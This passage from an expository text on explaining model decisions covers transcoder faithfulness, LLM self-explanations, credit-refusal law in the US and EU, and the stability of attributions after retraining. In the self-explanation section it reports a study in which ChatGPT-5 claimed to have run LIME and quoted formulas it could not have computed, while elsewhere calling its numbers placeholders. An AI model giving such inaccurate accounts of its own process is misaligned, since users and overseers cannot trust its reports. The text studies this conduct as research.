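Later work has examined how far to trust the replacement, using measures such as the replacement score, which is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that travels through units without passing through correction terms. A more lenient measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit. Ameisen and colleagues reported a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for an 18-layer model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reached about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although scores for different models aren't directly comparable.

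These scores can fall when the original model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and analysed the edited model with a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 but the completeness score by only about 0.06. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score. A developer who updates a model would therefore need to check its transcoder again, preferably with the replacement score, which is stricter.

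High scores do not guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, shows this with a small network whose workings are known. The network's output is true if exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The network first checks each pair and then combines the results. The transcoder reproduced every output but skipped the second step. It had units for the four input combinations that make the output true, and these units wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's graph would suggest that the network had memorised the answers.

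The training penalty encourages such shortcuts, because it rises when another unit activates but barely changes when an active unit writes to more layers. In a longer post about the same work, nearly all the credit in one transcoder's graphs for Gemma 2 2B came from the first two layers, while transcoders trained separately for each layer spread it evenly. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma.

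Implementation invariance, the requirement that equivalent models receive the same explanation, makes sense when we want to explain a lender's score. It is unhelpful inside a language model, where we want to find out which of several equivalent mechanisms the model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that matching outputs cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same ones. Arora and colleagues avoid part of the problem by tracing credit between the model's own neurons. They still use a linear replacement for the backward pass, but they don't have to correct the errors of a trained transcoder.

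### When models explain their own answers

A language model can also write an attribution and a counterfactual for its own answer. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), using a task where the model decides whether two records describe the same thing. One record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. A good attribution would give most of the credit to "D850" and "D750", and a good counterfactual would make them match.

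Teofili and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets with three styles of prompt. Each model had to return its decision, a score for each feature and a changed pair of records that would reverse the decision. For explanations that used whole fields, such as the model number, the decision reversed in only 63% to 81% of cases when they gave the changed records back to the models.

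They also measured how much of a model's stated attribution belonged to the features changed in its own counterfactual:

| Model | Share of attribution on the changed fields |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 72% to 78% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 28% to 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% to 34% |

(The paper's figure reverses the labels for Claude and ChatGPT-5, but the text's account of how each prompt style affected each model fits only this order.) When the features were single words, the share was between 3% and 25% across all three models.

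A low share does not prove that either explanation is wrong. In the original loan example, both explanations are correct, but the share is only 55%, because the counterfactual changes the two features with attributions of 6 each, which make up 12 of the total 22. A counterfactual that changed every field would score 100% without being any better. The failed counterfactuals are stronger evidence against the self-explanations, because rerunning the model shows directly that those counterfactuals are false.

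Teofili and colleagues then asked each model 20 times how it had produced its explanations. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but in some answers it said the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama described different methods for different records. LIME has to run the model on many altered inputs, so a model could not have run it while writing a single reply.

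Methods that did rerun the models gave better explanations. One of them, CERTA, changes a record until the decision flips, so its counterfactuals reversed the decision every time. Such searches require a lot of computation, so Teofili and colleagues also built a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects a model's self-explanations from all three prompt styles, keeps the features that most often rank near the top, and searches only among those. Ellmer was nearly as effective as the full search while processing between a tenth and a hundredth as much text. It adds more features if the total attribution of the selected ones is too low, but it could still miss an important feature that the model's self-explanations left out.

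## Which kind of explanation do the law and affected people need?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant its main reasons. In Europe, people can ask how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, and the EU's highest court has suggested that one answer is to show how different data would have changed the result. An attribution is closer to what the American rule requires and a counterfactual is closer to what the European court suggested, but neither legal system prescribes a method.

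### Principal reasons under Regulation B

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not let lenders tell applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score, according to a BankersOnline post that quotes the regulation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history from 1976 that gives examples of reasons applicants would benefit from knowing, such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

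*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

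For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for each factor. The lender can use the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

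Both methods are attributions, and they differ only in their baseline. If a scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, a factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average, so the factors with the largest shortfalls have the most negative SHAP values.

Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 80:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Maximum points |
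|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 |
| Payment record | 35 | 45 | 42 | 50 |
| Time in job | 15 | 22 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 107 | 140 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects the payment record (10 points short) and time in job (7 short). The second selects income (15 short) and the payment record (7 short). An applicant who received the first pair of reasons would not learn that income is the only factor that could have closed the 20-point gap by itself. A perfect payment record would have brought the total to only 95, and so would the maximum for time in job.

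More complicated models don't have separate points for each factor. SHAP is a natural way to extend the CFPB's methods to such a model, but the baseline can determine whether the main reason is relevant to the decision at all. In the original loan example, the short credit history never affects the decision. It still has the largest attribution if the baseline is all eight possible applicants, but the smallest if the baseline is the two applicants the lender would accept. A comparison with people who just passed therefore seems the safer method to extend.

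Some of the CFPB's other rules concern the decision rather than the score. If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so SHAP values for the score would explain the wrong stage. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders may also have to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but those factors do not count as the reasons for the refusal.

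### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. A 2023 circular covers the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawal removed the bureau's advice on how the duty applies to complex models, but not the duty itself. The current commentary still covers credit scoring systems and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

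Regulation B also changed on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programs for particular groups. The requirement to give specific reasons remains in the commentary.

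### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

The European case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. It argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

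An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The values for each factor would have been much like attributions. With the formula and the ranges, she could also have worked out counterfactuals for her score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which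 a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

This comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a suggestion. The Vienna court may accept such an explanation, and the judgment does not rule out other kinds.

A counterfactual alone might also not be enough, because people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. In the loan example, the counterfactual leaves out credit history, which the lender also scores, so the lender would have to add a list of the data it used.

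It is also unclear which result the explanation should address. The judgment gives a credit profile as an example of a result, but CK complained after a phone company refused her a contract. Dun & Bradstreet could tell her how a different age or address would have changed her score. To tell her which changes would have got her the contract, it would also need to know the score the company required.

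The CJEU based the right to an explanation on the right to contest an automated decision, and a person might contest a decision even if they can't change anything about themselves. CK could object to the use of her age or address, so an explanation limited to features she can change might not be enough.

Companies can no longer use trade secrecy as a general reason to withhold an explanation. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that the explanation should cover both which data the company used and how it used them.

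### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets people ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, for the main elements of a decision and the role the system played in it. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. "Main elements" could mean the largest attributions, the features in a counterfactual, or something less technical.

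Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. In the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the proposal for that change, officials explained that no system counts as high-risk without those rules, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. Credit applicants are among those who have to wait, since credit assessment is one of the postponed uses listed in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

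The amended Act does not cover high-risk systems that were already in use before the classification rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. As written, this could let a private lender keep using an old model without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably add most to the GDPR for decisions in which a person takes part, since the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

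### Would a retrained model give the same reasons?

A lender can retrain its model on the same data, get almost the same predictions, and find that the reasons have changed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: the order reflects how much the model relies on each feature.
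- Stable: the order stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is a different property from the completeness of SHAP values.)

The proof uses two features that carry much the same information. Training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another, equally good, that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to order the features differently for the two models, so it can't also be stable, which requires the same order for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by treating the two features as tied.

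The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and the feature that the first tree happens to choose captures most of the information the two features share. Under the paper's assumptions, that feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.8, the factor is about 2.8, even though the two features are equally informative. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

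Caraker and colleagues give a lending example with two features, annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is typically between 0.7 and 0.85 in absolute value. If a lender retrains its model 20 times, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the other half. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They think the true share is probably higher, because the survey had limited power to detect instability.

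They conclude that the reasons in a refusal notice can change with the random seed. But their theorem and survey are about importance across a whole dataset, whereas a notice concerns one applicant. If an applicant has a very low income and an average debt ratio, income will usually be the main reason, because a feature at its average value gets little or no attribution in a simple model. The reasons are more likely to change with the seed for an applicant who does badly on both.

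Suppose a lender converts each applicant's income and debt ratio to marks, where 0 is average and higher is better. It accepts anyone who scores at least 0. One version of its model uses only income, and a retrained version uses only the debt ratio. The two marks usually agree, so the versions make similar predictions. An applicant has a mark of −1 on both.

| | First version | Retrained version | Average of the two |
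|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 × income | 2 × debt ratio | income + debt ratio |
| Applicant's score | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Attribution of income | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution of debt ratio | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Decision if only income rises to 0 | accept | refuse | refuse |
| Decision if both rise to 0 | accept | accept | accept |

All three models refuse the applicant with the same score, but for different reasons.

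### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance. They report that this reduces the rate of ranking flips to below 1%. The drawback is that equally informative features come out tied.

Whether 25 models are enough depends on the features. The paper's formula for the number of models is 2.71·σ²/Δ², where Δ is the typical gap in importance between two features and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. If Δ is a third of σ, the formula gives 25. With normally distributed gaps, averaging over 25 models would still rank the two features in the wrong order about 5% of the time. Δ has to be nearly half of σ for 25 models to bring this below 1%.

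Ties are a minor problem for refusal notices because Regulation B does not require lenders to rank their reasons. If income and the debt ratio tie, a lender can disclose both. A tie matters only if it falls at the cut-off, for example between a fourth reason and a fifth.

A bigger difficulty is that the reasons must describe the score the lender actually used. If the lender still decides with the first version of its model, the averaged attribution of −1 for the debt ratio is wrong, because that version ignores the debt ratio. The lender would have to use the average of the 25 models' scores for its decisions too. The averaged SHAP values would then be the correct SHAP values for the averaged score, because SHAP values are linear. The importance scores in the paper don't have this property, because they discard the sign of each SHAP value before averaging.

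### Counterfactuals can fail after retraining too

The same table shows how a counterfactual can fail after a lender retrains its model. The first version would have accepted the applicant with an average income. If the applicant reaches that income and applies again after the retraining, the new version still rejects them unless the raise has also improved their debt ratio enough. The counterfactual that raises both marks works under all three models, but it includes a change that the first version did not require.

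In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained neural networks after small changes, such as a different random starting point or the removal of one training example, and found that the old counterfactuals often stopped working. Choosing a counterfactual further from the original input, which earlier work had recommended for simpler models, did not reliably prevent this. Counterfactuals were more likely to keep working if the network classified them with high confidence and its output changed slowly around them.

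Neither kind of explanation is therefore a reliable guide to a future model. But a lender can guarantee a counterfactual by promising to accept anyone who makes the stated change within, say, six months, even if the model changes in the meantime. It cannot guarantee an attribution this way, because an attribution doesn't specify a change for the applicant to make.

### What people do with the explanations

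Several controlled studies have compared counterfactuals with other explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Participants saw counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or, in the control group, descriptions that explained nothing. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group, but not more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. They were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

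Celar and Byrne (2023) found a similar split in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains*. They ran four experiments with 731 people in total, on a familiar subject (alcohol and driving) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety). Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted the AI's decisions no better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. When participants made the decisions themselves, counterfactuals did improve their accuracy more.

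The causal explanations in that research were sentences such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". They name a factor without giving a number, so they are more like the reasons in an American refusal notice than a list of SHAP values. The results don't suggest that replacing such reasons with counterfactuals would help people predict a model's decisions.

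Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared counterfactuals, attributions and two other kinds of explanation. People worked with an AI model on two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting what type of forest covers a piece of land. Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, which participants knew little about, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, attributions achieved more of them than the other explanations did, and counterfactuals did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model.

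People can prefer counterfactuals without understanding the model any better, so satisfaction is a poor measure of which explanation to require. The 2017 SHAP study asked people to divide credit, which did not test this kind of understanding either. Participants in all these experiments also judged a system as outsiders. A refused applicant has to decide whether to correct a record, contest the decision or apply again, and predicting the model's decision about somebody else is at best a rough substitute for making that choice.
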